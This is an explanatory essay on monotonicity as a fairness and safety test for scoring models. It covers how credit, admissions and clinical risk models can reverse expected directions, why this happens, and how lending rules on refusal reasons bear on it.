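# Nonmonotonicity as a safety and fairness test for scoring models

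## What it means for a score to move the wrong way

A scoring model is a computer program that takes facts about a case and returns a number or a ranked class, which someone uses to make a decision. Banks score loan applicants this way, and admissions offices, courts and hospitals have used similar models. People who rely on such a model usually have some idea of which way its output should move when an input changes. Suppose a woman applies for a loan, states a monthly income of $3,000 and gets a score of 640. She then remembers a small raise and corrects the figure to $3,200, changing nothing else, and the score drops to 625. That looks wrong even before anybody knows whether she would have repaid. Searching for drops like this requires only the model, two inputs and a view about which of the two should score higher, so it can be done without repayment records.

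### The definition

A model's *score* is the number or class it returns, and a *feature* is one of the values it takes as input, such as income or months overdue. A feature's *expected direction* is the way a stakeholder, such as a lender or regulator, says the score should move when that feature rises and the others stay fixed. A model is *monotone* in a feature if its score never moves against the expected direction, though the score may stay level. A *reversal* is any case where the score does move against it, and the two inputs that show the reversal, here the two versions of the woman's form, are a *violating pair*.

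Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, write the model as f(x, z), where z is the feature in question and x stands for all the others. If the score should rise with z, the model is monotone in z when

f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every d > 0.

If the score should fall as z rises, the inequality reverses. Many credit models return a probability of default instead of a score, so their output should fall as income rises, though we still expect applicants with higher incomes to be better credit risks. For a smooth model, a score that should rise with z must have a slope in z that is never negative.

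Because the sign is ≥ and not >, a model that ignores income altogether is monotone in income, and so is a model that stops adding points above some level. The word "every" is much more demanding. It covers all combinations of the other features, including combinations that no applicant has ever had, so a model that behaves as expected in 999 cases out of 1,000 fails on account of the last one. (How badly it fails is another question, with several competing answers.)

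The condition also concerns two inputs at once, unlike most rules a lender might write down. An auditor can check one applicant at a time that people with no income get no loan, but no single score can break monotonicity. The woman's 625 and her 640 may each be sensible scores, even though together they violate the condition.

### What else may change between the two cases

The formula holds every other feature fixed. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) calls this *weak monotonicity* and also defines a *strong* version, in which the other features may differ in any way. Under the strong version, anyone with a higher income must score at least as high as anyone with a lower one, whatever their debts. "Strong" does not mean that the increase is steep or strict.

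Taken literally, the strong version requires a score that is monotone in income to depend on income alone, which few lenders would want. If two applicants have equal incomes but different debts, each has at least the other's income, so each must score at least as high as the other, and their scores must be equal. Sharma and Wehrheim note that "monotonicity" in the literature most often means the weak version, and it has that meaning from here on.

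They also define *group monotonicity*, for a set of features that may rise together. In its weak form, the features in the group rise or stay level, everything outside the group stays fixed, and the score must not fall. This sounds like an additional requirement on the model, but it isn't one, provided the model accepts every combination of feature values. Any joint rise breaks down into steps that raise one feature at a time, and if the score fell over the whole journey it must have fallen on at least one step. A model that is weakly monotone in each feature of the group is weakly monotone in the group. What the group version does give a tester is a larger stock of pairs to try. (The strong form of group monotonicity lets features outside the group vary freely and, by the same argument as before, makes the score depend on the group alone.)

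Terminology varies between papers. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) calls the weak property "individual monotonicity" and illustrates it with default risk and the number of past-due payments. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) uses "strong" and "weak" to describe comparisons between two features. In that paper, strong pairwise monotonicity means that an increase in one feature always moves the score at least as much as an equal increase in the other. For example, a lender might require that an additional payment more than three months overdue move the score at least as much as an additional payment that is less overdue.

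A small example from Sharma and Wehrheim shows how these definitions work on an actual model. A bank has five past decisions, with income in thousands of dollars and loans that run from "no" through "low" and "medium" to "high":

| Income | Children | Contract length | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 17.8 | 3 | 5 | no |
| 39.0 | 0 | 11 | medium |
| 25.5 | 2 | 15 | medium |
| 100.0 | 1 | 20 | high |

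The rows are sorted by contract length, and the loan never shrinks going down the table. The same is true when the rows are sorted by income. It is not true when they are sorted by number of children, because the applicant with one child has the high loan and the applicant with three has none.

Suppose that training on this table yields a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions about the features. For contracts shorter than 10, the tree gives no loan to incomes below 30 and a high loan to incomes of 30 or more. For contracts of 10 or longer, it gives a medium loan to incomes below 50 and a high loan to incomes of 50 or more. The tree classifies all five rows correctly. But an applicant with an income of 30 and no children gets a high loan with a contract of 9 and a medium loan with a contract of 10. The longer contract lowers the loan class, although the training table is monotone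 in contract length. The same thing happens at every income from 30 to just under 50. None of the five rows combines a short contract with an income of 30 or more, so checking the tree against its training data would not reveal the fault.

The tree is monotone in income, because raising income at any fixed contract length never lowers the loan. But an applicant with an income of 30 and a contract of 9 gets a high loan, while one with an income of 40 and a contract of 10 gets a medium loan. This pair violates group monotonicity for income and contract together, since the loan falls even though both features rise. It is not evidence against weak monotonicity in income, because the contract changed too. Raising income from 30 to 40 with the contract still at 9 leaves the loan at high, and lengthening the contract to 10 then lowers it to medium.

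### Where the direction comes from

People, not the formula, decide which way a score should move, so a test for reversals is only as good as their judgment. When Sharma and Wehrheim tested 90 models, they took the list of monotone features from earlier work and from "our own assumptions about the domain". For a dataset in which the model predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, the list held age, weekly working hours, capital gains and education. A tester with a different list could reach a different verdict on the same model.

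Credit scoring provides a practical example of such a list. A scorecard sorts each feature into bands and awards points for each band, and the applicant's score is based on the sum. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two scorecards from a public set of 150,000 borrowers. They dropped age and number of dependents for fairness reasons, and wrote down a direction for each of the remaining eight features before drawing any bands.

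| Feature | Default risk as it rises | Stated reason | Outside the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | falls | more money available | missing values |
| Debt payments and living costs as a share of income | rises | less income available | |
| Card and personal credit in use, as a share of limits | rises | none beyond the direction | |
| Open loans and credit lines | rises | none beyond the direction | zero |
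| Real-estate loans | rises | none beyond the direction | zero |
| Times 30–59, 60–89 or 90+ days late (three features) | rises | earlier delays | |

Only income and the debt ratio have a rationale that describes anything like a mechanism. For several of the others, the "rationale" just restates the direction. This is probably normal for documents of this kind, and most lenders would agree with every row.

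The last column matters because having no loans differs from having few. An applicant with no loans may have little or no repayment history, so the lender knows less about them. Poretschkin and Naeven describe taking zero out of the order as common practice. Their hand-built card gives −3 points for no real-estate loans, +3 for one or two, −1 for three and −8 for four or more, where more points mean lower risk. An applicant who goes from zero loans to one therefore gains six points for taking on a debt, against the stated direction for that feature. This is a reversal if zero is included in the order, but it is what the card's makers intended if zero is exempt.

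Missing incomes work in a similar way. The hand-built card gives −3 points for a monthly income of up to 3,000 and +2 for leaving the income out, so a low earner would score five points higher with no income on file. This does not count as a reversal under the card's own specification, because "missing" has no place in the order of incomes, but an applicant might not find that explanation satisfying.

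The income feature also shows a slight disagreement between the data and the expectation that defaults fall as income rises. Before settling the bands, Poretschkin and Naeven split the borrowers with a known income into six groups of about equal size. The default rate rose from 8.80% in the lowest group to 9.12% in the next, then fell steadily to 4.38% in the highest. With roughly 14,000 borrowers in each group, that rise is about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Poretschkin and Naeven redrew the bands, and in the finished card the points rise with income throughout. They followed the expectation over the data, which seems right. However, the rule that each feature should run in one direction is an industry best practice, not a regulatory requirement.

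### Facts, norms and habits

The claim that a score should rise with income may rest on any of three grounds. One is factual, that people who earn more default less. Another is a norm, that a lender should not mark people down for earning more. The third is habit, since scores have always risen with income and one that didn't would be hard to explain to applicants. All three grounds support the same direction for income, but not for other features. It then matters which ground the tester had in mind, because evidence against one may not weaken another.

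Directions that state facts can be checked. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, used economic reasoning, earlier literature and the training data to choose directions for 63 of 125 features across five public credit datasets, and left the ambiguous features free. He then trained models with every chosen direction reversed. Their AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above those who repay, was on average 8.6% lower than that of unconstrained models, compared with 0.9% lower for models constrained in the chosen directions. On the dataset that Poretschkin and Naeven also used, the figures were 21.2% and 0.2%. This is good evidence that the list as a whole describes the world, but because the experiment reversed all the directions together, it doesn't show that each one is right. The evidence is weak for the 41 of the 63 directions that concern the accounts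 of Polish companies, where the reversed directions lowered AUC only 1.6 times as much as the chosen ones.

Some of Koklev's individual entries are debatable. In a Taiwanese credit-card dataset, he has default risk rise from married customers to single and other ones because the latter default more "on average". The formula requires a claim about what should happen to one person's score when only marital status changes, which is different from an average over groups. Marital status also has no natural order, so the order comes only from the numbers someone assigned to the categories.

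Habit is harder to identify because it is often presented as fact. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (2025) draws most of its restrictions from "universally accepted relationships" or from basic financial theory. Unlike theory, universal acceptance tells us about the people who judge borrowers rather than the borrowers themselves. FICO, the company behind the most familiar American credit score, is more candid in *Trusted AI*. It wants a model to be "palatable", meaning reasonable and acceptable to lenders, customers and regulators, and concedes that this is "a fuzzy gray concept". A business can legitimately want this kind of acceptance, but a model that reverses a direction based on habit alone may have picked up something true that nobody had noticed.

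Data cannot overturn a norm. Wang and Gupta name two norms, that a score should not penalise good attributes and that it should favour the less fortunate. For example, they say parking fines should rise with the length of the offence, pay should rise with the hours worked, and sicker patients should get higher transplant scores. If past fines had been lower for longer offences, that would be a reason to distrust the past fines. Norms can also forbid using a direction that the data support. US rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes as *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* generally require creditors to judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards, so an American lender could not simply adopt Koklev's direction for marital status, even if it is accurate.

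The same rules also constrain how age can affect a score. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but it must give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points as the most favoured class of younger applicants. Within each age group, scores can vary in either direction. Points may rise and fall among people in their thirties and forties, and a 70-year-old may get fewer than a 65-year-old as long as both get at least as many as the most favoured younger class. Koklev, who wants constraints to reflect facts, would leave age unconstrained by default because its relationship with risk is often U-shaped. Testing whether scores rise steadily with age would flag pairs that the rules allow, and testing without any assumption about age would miss pairs that the rules prohibit.

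## How trained models come to reverse an expected direction

Most scoring models are trained by a program that adjusts them until their scores fit a set of past cases. Each case carries a *label*, the recorded outcome the model should predict, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Unless someone adds a constraint, training doesn't take the expected direction into account. A model that lowers a score when income rises may have fitted noise, copied a bias in the labels, or reproduced a real pattern caused by a variable missing from the records. When two features are correlated, their separate effects may also differ in sign from their joint trend, and the people who kept the records may have treated some cases in a way that changed their outcomes. Identifying the cause is useful because more data should remove a reversal caused by noise but won't remove one caused by biased labels.

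A tester who finds a reversed direction should check how the data code each value before looking for a cause. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) analyses pneumonia records in which 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero. The dataset uses zero for any rate that staff did not measure or assumed to be normal. The model assigned high risk to heart rates between 10 and 30, so a tester who read the zeros literally would conclude that patients without a pulse were safer than patients with a slow one.

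### Sparse data

Wang and Gupta show how easily ordinary models produce reversals. They used records of 27,234 law students to train models to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. The models had two features, undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. If a law school used the predictions in admissions, most people would expect a higher GPA or LSAT score to help an applicant.

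A two-layer neural network trained on 19,064 examples gave some students lower scores for a higher GPA or LSAT. At an LSAT score of 15, it scored students with a GPA of 2.7 above students with a GPA of 3.5. At a GPA of 2.5, it scored an LSAT of 10 above an LSAT of 15. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, did the same for some students. Even a generalised additive model (GAM), which fits a separate curve to each feature and adds the results, scored some higher GPAs below lower ones. Wang and Gupta then trained a second GAM with monotonicity constraints, which kept both curves from falling.

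| Model | Constrained features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | none | 94.93% | 94.89% |
| GAM | GPA and LSAT | 94.90% | 94.97% |
| Neural network | none | 94.97% | 94.89% |
| Boosted trees | none | 95.04% | 94.80% |

The test accuracies are nearly the same, but they can't reveal a reversal and are weak evidence of how much the constraints worsen predictions. In the full dataset 94.86% of students passed, so predicting a pass for everybody would be about as accurate as any of these models. The test set held a fifth of the students, about 5,450, and the gap between the best and worst test accuracy is roughly nine students. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project, repeats the experiment on a somewhat smaller set of records. Its boosted trees identified 4 of the 125 failing students in the validation data and predicted a pass for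 everyone else.

The tutorial's training data has nineteen thousand examples for only two features, but the students are bunched together, which leaves some regions sparse. The average LSAT score is 36.8, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so a student with a 15 is about four standard deviations below average. The lowest score is 11. Wang and Gupta suggest that the models may have *overfitted* in such sparse regions, meaning that they fitted accidents of the training examples. When a region holds only a handful of students, their scores have almost no effect on the overall fit, and the shape of the model there depends on those few students and on how the model fills gaps.

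Wang and Gupta found reversals again in data on credit cards and on funding for school projects. The credit dataset covers 30,000 Taiwanese card users and records whether each one defaulted. For the simplest version of the experiment they used only marital status and the number of months a user was behind on payments in April 2005. Only 122 of the training examples were three or more months overdue, and the default rates among them jumped around. The unconstrained GAM followed the jumps, and scored people who were 5 to 6 months late as safer than people who were 2 to 3 months late. (The month may really be September. TensorFlow's version also labels the feature "April", but its code reads a column that the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) defines as September, the last of the six months on record.)

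Noise could easily produce such a dip. The repository's scale for lateness runs up to nine months, so if the 122 people were spread evenly over the values from three to nine, each value would have about 17 people. If the true default rate were, say, 70% at every value, the observed rates would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and two of the seven observed rates could differ by 15 points by chance.

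If a dip comes from overfitting, it should move or disappear when the model is retrained on different people. If it persists, it needs another explanation. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, predicted risk fell for patients over 100. They had trained the model on 100 resamples of the data, and the results varied enough to be consistent with constant risk from age 90 upwards. They therefore suspected mild overfitting, but noted that people who live that long may be unusually robust. For a jump in risk at age 86, they propose training on another sample to see whether it persists. New records are better for this than resamples of the old ones, because a fluke in the original data will tend to reappear in its resamples.

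*A Machine-Learned Comorbidity Index* (2026) plots patients' risk against a learned severity score and attributes local dips to small samples and sparse labels. Next to these plots it shows isotonic fits, the best-fitting curves that never fall. This explanation for the dips is plausible, but isotonic fits can't test it because they would flatten a real dip as well as a false one.

### Did the credit constraints remove only noise?

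If the dips in a model are noise, removing them should not make its predictions worse for new people. The credit experiment tests this, because Wang and Gupta also trained models on 24 features, with constraints on lateness in all six months.

| Features in the model | Training accuracy, unconstrained | Training accuracy, constrained | Test accuracy, unconstrained | Test accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
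| 2 | 82.07% | 82.06% | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| 24 | 82.44% | 82.35% | 82.02% | 80.86% |

The constraint did not lower test accuracy with two features, but test accuracy dropped by 1.16 points with 24. Wang and Gupta believe the drop was due to the randomness of the sample, since training accuracy hardly changed.

The test set had about 6,000 people, so an accuracy near 82% has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 6,000), or about 0.5 percentage points. If the two models had been tested on separate random groups of that size, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 0.7 points, and chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in ten. The paper's explanation is reasonable under that assumption.

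But they describe one random split of each dataset, so both models were probably tested on the same 6,000 people, and a difficult sample should have lowered the accuracy of both. The constrained model made about 70 more mistakes. For a net loss of 70 to fall within the usual 95% range of chance, the models would have to classify nearly 1,300 people differently, or more than a fifth of the test set. That seems like a lot for two models of the same type whose training accuracies differ by 0.09 points. An unlucky training run is still possible, and repeating the training would show whether that was the cause.

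Koklev provides better evidence from the same dataset. He trained boosted trees in three software libraries, with and without constraints on nine features, and resampled 9,000 test customers 1,000 times, scoring both models on the same customers each time. The constraints lowered AUC by 0.8% in one library and by 1.2% in the other two, and none of the 95% intervals included zero, so a small real loss looks more likely than none. Because the loss in AUC appears on new customers, it suggests that the constraints removed a pattern that recurs, unless constrained training simply fits less well. That pattern may be in another of the nine features, and the dips in the unconstrained model's curve for lateness may well be "spurious", as Koklev calls them.

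### Biased labels

A model can also reverse an expected direction because the people who labeled its training data did. In an invented example from Wang and Gupta, a model uses a candidate's years of experience to predict how highly a reviewer will rate their résumé. The predicted rating falls as experience increases in two ranges. The drop among candidates with little experience comes from overfitting, while the drop among those with a great deal of experience comes from age discrimination in the training ratings.

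The two falls look alike on a graph, and a monotonicity constraint removes both, but they respond differently to more data. With ten times as many résumés rated by the same reviewers, the first fall would probably smooth out and the second would become sharper. Test accuracy doesn't expose the second fall as an error, because the test labels contain the same discrimination. As Wang and Gupta point out, the constraint may even lower test accuracy when the training and test data are both biased, so a fairer model could appear worse.

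To identify biased labels, a tester needs a second measure of the outcome that doesn't share the bias. For résumés, other reviewers could rate the same candidates with all dates removed, or the employer could look at how the people it hired performed. If the fall disappears under the new measure, the old labels were probably biased. Recording a loan default involves less judgment than rating a résumé, but it still involves some. If a bank gave its long-standing customers extra time before recording a default, its data would make them look safer than they were.

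### A variable missing from the records

Reversals can also arise when labels are accurate and data is plentiful. Grading standards differ between universities, and Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a GPA of 2.7. Excellent and weak students there would have the same GPA, and the model has no data on which university each student attended.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one university gives every student a 2.7, and 95% of its students pass the bar. At every other university, 80% of students with a 2.7 pass, and 90% of students with a 3.5. If four fifths of all students with a 2.7 come from the first university, the pass rate at 2.7 is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which is higher than the 90% at 3.5. A model that sees only GPA and is trained only for accuracy should therefore score a 2.7 above a 3.5. This is unfair to students with a 3.5, and it overrates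 students who earned a 2.7 at other universities.

A lender's files could contain a similar pattern. If loan officers approved low earners only after a reassuring interview, and nobody recorded how it went, the low earners in the files might default less often than people with slightly higher incomes. A model trained on those files would then favour low earners who had never been interviewed.

This sort of reversal persists when the model is retrained on new people from the same universities or the same loan officers. Adding the missing variable should remove it. If the bump at 2.7 disappears when the university is added to the model, that is good evidence that differences between universities caused it. The hard part is knowing which variable to add. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) looked for candidates by asking clinicians to rank groups of intensive care patients by their risk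 of death, then comparing this ranking with actual mortality. Its hypothesis was that the largest disagreements marked either a mistake by the clinicians or a hidden variable. Some did look like mistakes. For example, the clinicians appeared to overestimate the danger of being over 80 for patients whose other measurements were not especially bad. A disagreement between experts and the data is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that a variable is missing.

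### Correlated features

Sometimes the direction reverses because the model includes another relevant variable. Suppose that people with higher incomes repay more often, and so do people with more savings. If two people have the same savings, the one with the higher income has saved a smaller share of it and might be less likely to repay. Higher income would then predict better repayment overall, but worse repayment once savings are held fixed.

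For a linear model with two features there is an exact condition for this. Let r(x,y) be the correlation between income x and repayment y, and let u be savings. With all three variables scaled to have a standard deviation of one, the weight on income is

[r(x,y) − r(x,u) · r(u,y)] / [1 − r(x,u)²].

If income has a correlation of 0.1 with repayment and 0.5 with savings, and savings have a correlation of 0.4 with repayment, the weight on income is (0.1 − 0.2) / 0.75, or about −0.13. The sign flips because the product of the two correlations that involve savings exceeds the correlation between income and repayment. *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects* (2015) extends this reasoning to sets of added variables and shows that the sign cannot flip when the corresponding product is smaller than the original correlation. A tester can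 also use the result to work out how strongly an unrecorded variable would have to be related to both the feature and the outcome to flip the sign, and this threshold is lower when the original correlation is weak.

When two features are almost copies of each other, their weights can take opposite signs because the data contain little information about which feature matters. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) works through the case of two features with a correlation r close to 1. The data determine the effect of their sum well, but the features rarely differ, and the variance of their difference shrinks in proportion to 1 − r. At r = 0.95 it is a twentieth of what it would be for uncorrelated features, which makes the standard error of the estimated difference between their weights about 4.5 times as large. One feature may get a large positive weight and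 the other a large negative one, and their contributions nearly cancel for anyone who resembles the training data.

Removing one of the two features and retraining will usually restore the expected sign in either situation. To tell the situations apart, the tester can keep both features and train on several samples. If the sign on income varies across samples, the data can't separate income from savings. If it stays negative, income probably does have a negative effect when savings are held fixed, and someone has to decide whether the expected direction was meant to apply in that case.

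Some features are also calculated from others. The debt ratio in the scorecards of Poretschkin and Naeven, for example, has income as its denominator. Suppose the woman who corrected her income from $3,000 to $3,200 has debt payments and living costs totaling $1,200 a month. Her ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.375. A test that raises her income but holds the ratio at 0.40 doesn't reproduce her correction, because it compares her with somebody whose costs are $1,280. A lender may still want the score to rise in that case, since that person has more money left over than her original form showed.

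The six lateness features in the card data have a similar problem. Someone who is six months behind in September should have been about five months behind in August, so raising the September figure from two to six while leaving August at one creates an impossible customer. The training data should contain no such customers, so a reversal there mostly reflects how the model extrapolates.

### Treatment that changed the outcome

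The best-known reversal in medicine dates from the mid-1990s. A large project in the United States was comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues recount that one method produced human-readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

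Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others. If untreated asthmatics had a 20% risk of death, for example, and intensive care cut it to 8%, a model trained on the records would learn to predict 8%. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might then send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

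The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight. They knew how to fix the asthma problem in the networks too, but they worried because they had no good way to find out what else the networks had learned, such as a similar pattern for pregnant women.

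Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model, a generalized additive model (GAM) with a few added terms for pairs of features, on 9,847 patients from the project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation before anyone edited the model.

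*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) predicts that adding a feature highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model would probably reveal that asthma by itself raises the risk. A record of intensive care might serve as that feature. It would help diagnose the reversal, but a model used to decide on admission could not take it as an input, because the care comes after that decision.

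Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, compared predicted risk with recorded treatments in data from intensive care units. High blood creatinine is a sign of failing kidneys, yet the risk of death peaked at around 3.5 mg/dL and then fell. The fall coincided with greater use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis. Risk also began to fall at a blood sodium level of about 150 mEq/L, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. This doesn't prove that the treatments caused the declines, but any other explanation would have to account for why risk changed at the same levels as treatment.

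The location of a reversal can be a clue to its cause. Real treatment thresholds tend to be round numbers, while there is no reason to expect noise to produce reversals at round numbers in particular. In simulations by Lengerich and colleagues, risk dropped suddenly at a badly placed threshold when doctors followed it strictly, and declined more gradually when they followed it loosely.

Treatment might also explain why card users who were 5 to 6 months late looked safer than those who were 2 to 3 months late. A bank may pursue its most overdue customers harder or offer them easier terms, which may lead some of them to pay. Noise is the simpler explanation with so few examples, but the bank's collection records could show whether treatment played a part.

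Whether such a pattern needs correcting depends on what the score is for. In a talk on the pneumonia model, Caruana (2022) said it was a good model for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it, which the model was never trained to predict.

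## Why a reversal is a fairness concern

Suppose the lender's cut-off is 630. The woman whose score fell from 640 to 625 when she corrected her monthly income from $3,000 to $3,200 would have got the loan at the lower income, but the lender refuses her at the higher one. She can complain that a higher income should never make a lender refuse someone a loan, that the lender can't give her a sensible reason for the refusal, and that she would have done better to leave the mistake on the form. None of these complaints depends on the model's accuracy or on how it treats any group she belongs to.

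### Losing by having more of a merit

Wang and Gupta describe their approach as deontological, meaning that it judges a model by whether it follows a rule rather than by its results over a population. The rule here is that certain inputs may never count against a person. On this view, a single breach wrongs the person affected even if the model treats thousands of others well, so the lender can't answer the woman by pointing to the model's accuracy or approval rates. Such a rule also has a practical advantage, because a guarantee about how the model responds to its inputs still holds when the mix of applicants changes, whereas approval rates that are equal in one year's data may be unequal in the next.

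The same rule can protect people who have a claim based on need. An emergency room might require that, of two otherwise equal patients, the one who has waited longer goes first. Many societies expect a court not to punish a juvenile more harshly than an adult for the same crime. A scholarship model could respect both merit and need, with scores that never fall as grades rise or as family poverty rises. These two conditions don't conflict, because each holds the other feature fixed. They don't settle how much poverty should make up for lower grades, which is probably what people would argue about most.

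Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment via Monotonic Fairness*, consider classifiers that must select balanced shares of different demographic groups. A rejected person may feel resentment, they argue, if someone with the same qualifications but from another group would have got a better outcome, or if they would have done better themselves with worse qualifications, such as a lower test score. The second case is a reversal, which can arise when a classifier has to balance the groups without using group membership directly. If an underselected group is common in one band of test scores and rare in the band above, favouring the lower band improves the balance. Cole and Williamson propose monotonicity constraints to balance the groups while avoiding both kinds of resentment.

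Resentment seems better as a sign of unfairness than as a definition of it. People resent some fair decisions. Also, the woman can't resent the effect of her raise if she never learns about it, but the lender treats her the same way whether or not she knows.

A better-known principle is that similar people should receive similar treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2012) makes this precise by measuring how different any two people are and requiring that their treatment differ by no more than that. This limits the size of the difference in treatment but not its direction. If a lender decides that a $200 difference in income justifies a difference of up to 20 points, the condition allows the woman's 15-point drop as well as a 15-point rise. By contrast, a model that gives 400 points to an income of $2,999 and 700 to an income of $3,000 is monotone, but it treats two nearly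 identical people very differently. Wang and Gupta write that the similarity principle aims for equal outcomes, while theirs ensures that any unequal treatment is "unequal in the appropriate direction".

Applying the similarity principle also requires much more information. Someone has to decide how a difference in debts compares with a difference in income for every pair of applicants. Monotonicity requires only an order within one feature, and it doesn't determine who should score higher when one person has the higher income and the other has the lower debts. It is therefore easier to agree on but protects fewer people. A lender could impose both conditions.

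One objection is that the expected direction may itself reflect a contested value judgement. Scores that rise with the length of a credit history favour older people over recent immigrants, and Wang and Gupta acknowledge that using standardised tests or grades to allocate goods raises its own ethical issues. Constraining a model to follow such a direction could make a debatable choice look like a technical requirement.

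The constraint never forces a model to use the feature, because a score that stays level as the feature increases is still monotone. A critic who wants law schools to drop the LSAT and a defender of the test can both accept that, as long as the test counts, a higher result shouldn't hurt an applicant. Removing the constraint wouldn't remove the value judgment. An unconstrained model learns from past decisions and outcomes where a feature raises or lowers the score, and nobody has to write those directions down or defend them.

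I find this reply convincing when people disagree about whether to use a feature, but much weaker when they disagree about the sign of its effect.

Some people think a grant programme should favour poorer schools, while others would favour schools with more resources to carry out a project. If a programme imposed both constraints, so that the score could neither rise nor fall with poverty, then poverty could not affect the score. That may be an acceptable compromise, but it isn't neutral, because poorer schools would get none of the preference that some people think they deserve.

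### Explaining a refusal

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant either the specific reasons or a notice of the right to request them. This requirement is in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The reasons must include the principal ones, and citing internal standards or saying that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough.

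This duty does not prohibit reversals. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, which interprets the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must also disclose a real reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

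The lender could therefore refuse the woman and truthfully give "income" as the reason, but she would almost certainly take it to mean that her income was too low. "Insufficient income" would be false. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022) includes some reasons that imply no direction, such as "Type of occupation", and others that do, such as "Insufficient credit experience". A lender can truthfully give "Insufficient credit experience" only if more experience would have helped that applicant.

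A reason that omits the direction also does little for one of the original purposes of the duty to give reasons. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, legislators wanted refused applicants to learn where they fell short, for example by having lived in an area for only a short time. Applicants can learn this from "length of residence" alone only if the model's score changes with it in the direction they assume.

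The duty to give reasons is still in force in late 2026, although much of the guidance around it has changed. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices that the agency withdrew in May 2025. One covered decisions based on complex algorithms. The other covered whether lenders that use AI may rely on the sample forms' checklist when its reasons don't match the real ones. The comment that reasons must be accurate still implies that lenders may not do this. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three major changes that took effect in July 2026, all to other parts of Regulation B.

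The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaces guidance from 2011. It lists interpretability measures and comparisons with other models as ways to check whether a model is conceptually sound, but its passages on testing and validation don't mention monotonicity. It sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices resulting from poor model management. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that the agencies rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. Neither the rule on reasons nor this guidance requires a test for reversals, so a bank that runs one is following its own judgment or industry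 practice.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, argue that credit models should have to be monotone in the relevant features, because otherwise they won't give reasonable explanations. The researchers, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, explain a refusal by comparing the refused applicant D with a reference applicant A whom the model would approve. They then divide the difference in predicted risk among the features. With two features, the contribution of the first is

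E₁ = ½ { [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)] },

where f is the log-odds of default, a transformed probability. Each bracket changes the first feature from A's value to D's while holding the second fixed, once at D's value and once at A's. With more features, the method averages over more such changes.

If the model is monotone and the refused applicant has the worse value of a feature, no bracket can be negative, so that feature can't appear to have helped. A reversal removes this guarantee, and an explanation might then show a missed payment as helping an applicant or a higher income as hurting one.

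Nair and colleagues tried the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features per customer. They expected six of the features to have a monotone relationship with default, so they trained one neural network constrained to be monotone in those six and another without constraints.

| Network | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.810 | 0.787 |
| Monotone in six features | 0.807 | 0.797 |

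The monotone network did slightly worse on the training data and slightly better on the test data, which suggests that the constraints reduced overfitting. But the evidence is fairly weak. The test set had only 5,000 customers, and if one in ten defaulted, each test AUC would have a standard error of about 0.012. The two networks also had different layer sizes and learning rates, so the constraints may not explain the whole difference. And since the researchers simulated the relationship between the features and default, the result is little evidence of how often real borrowers follow the expected directions.

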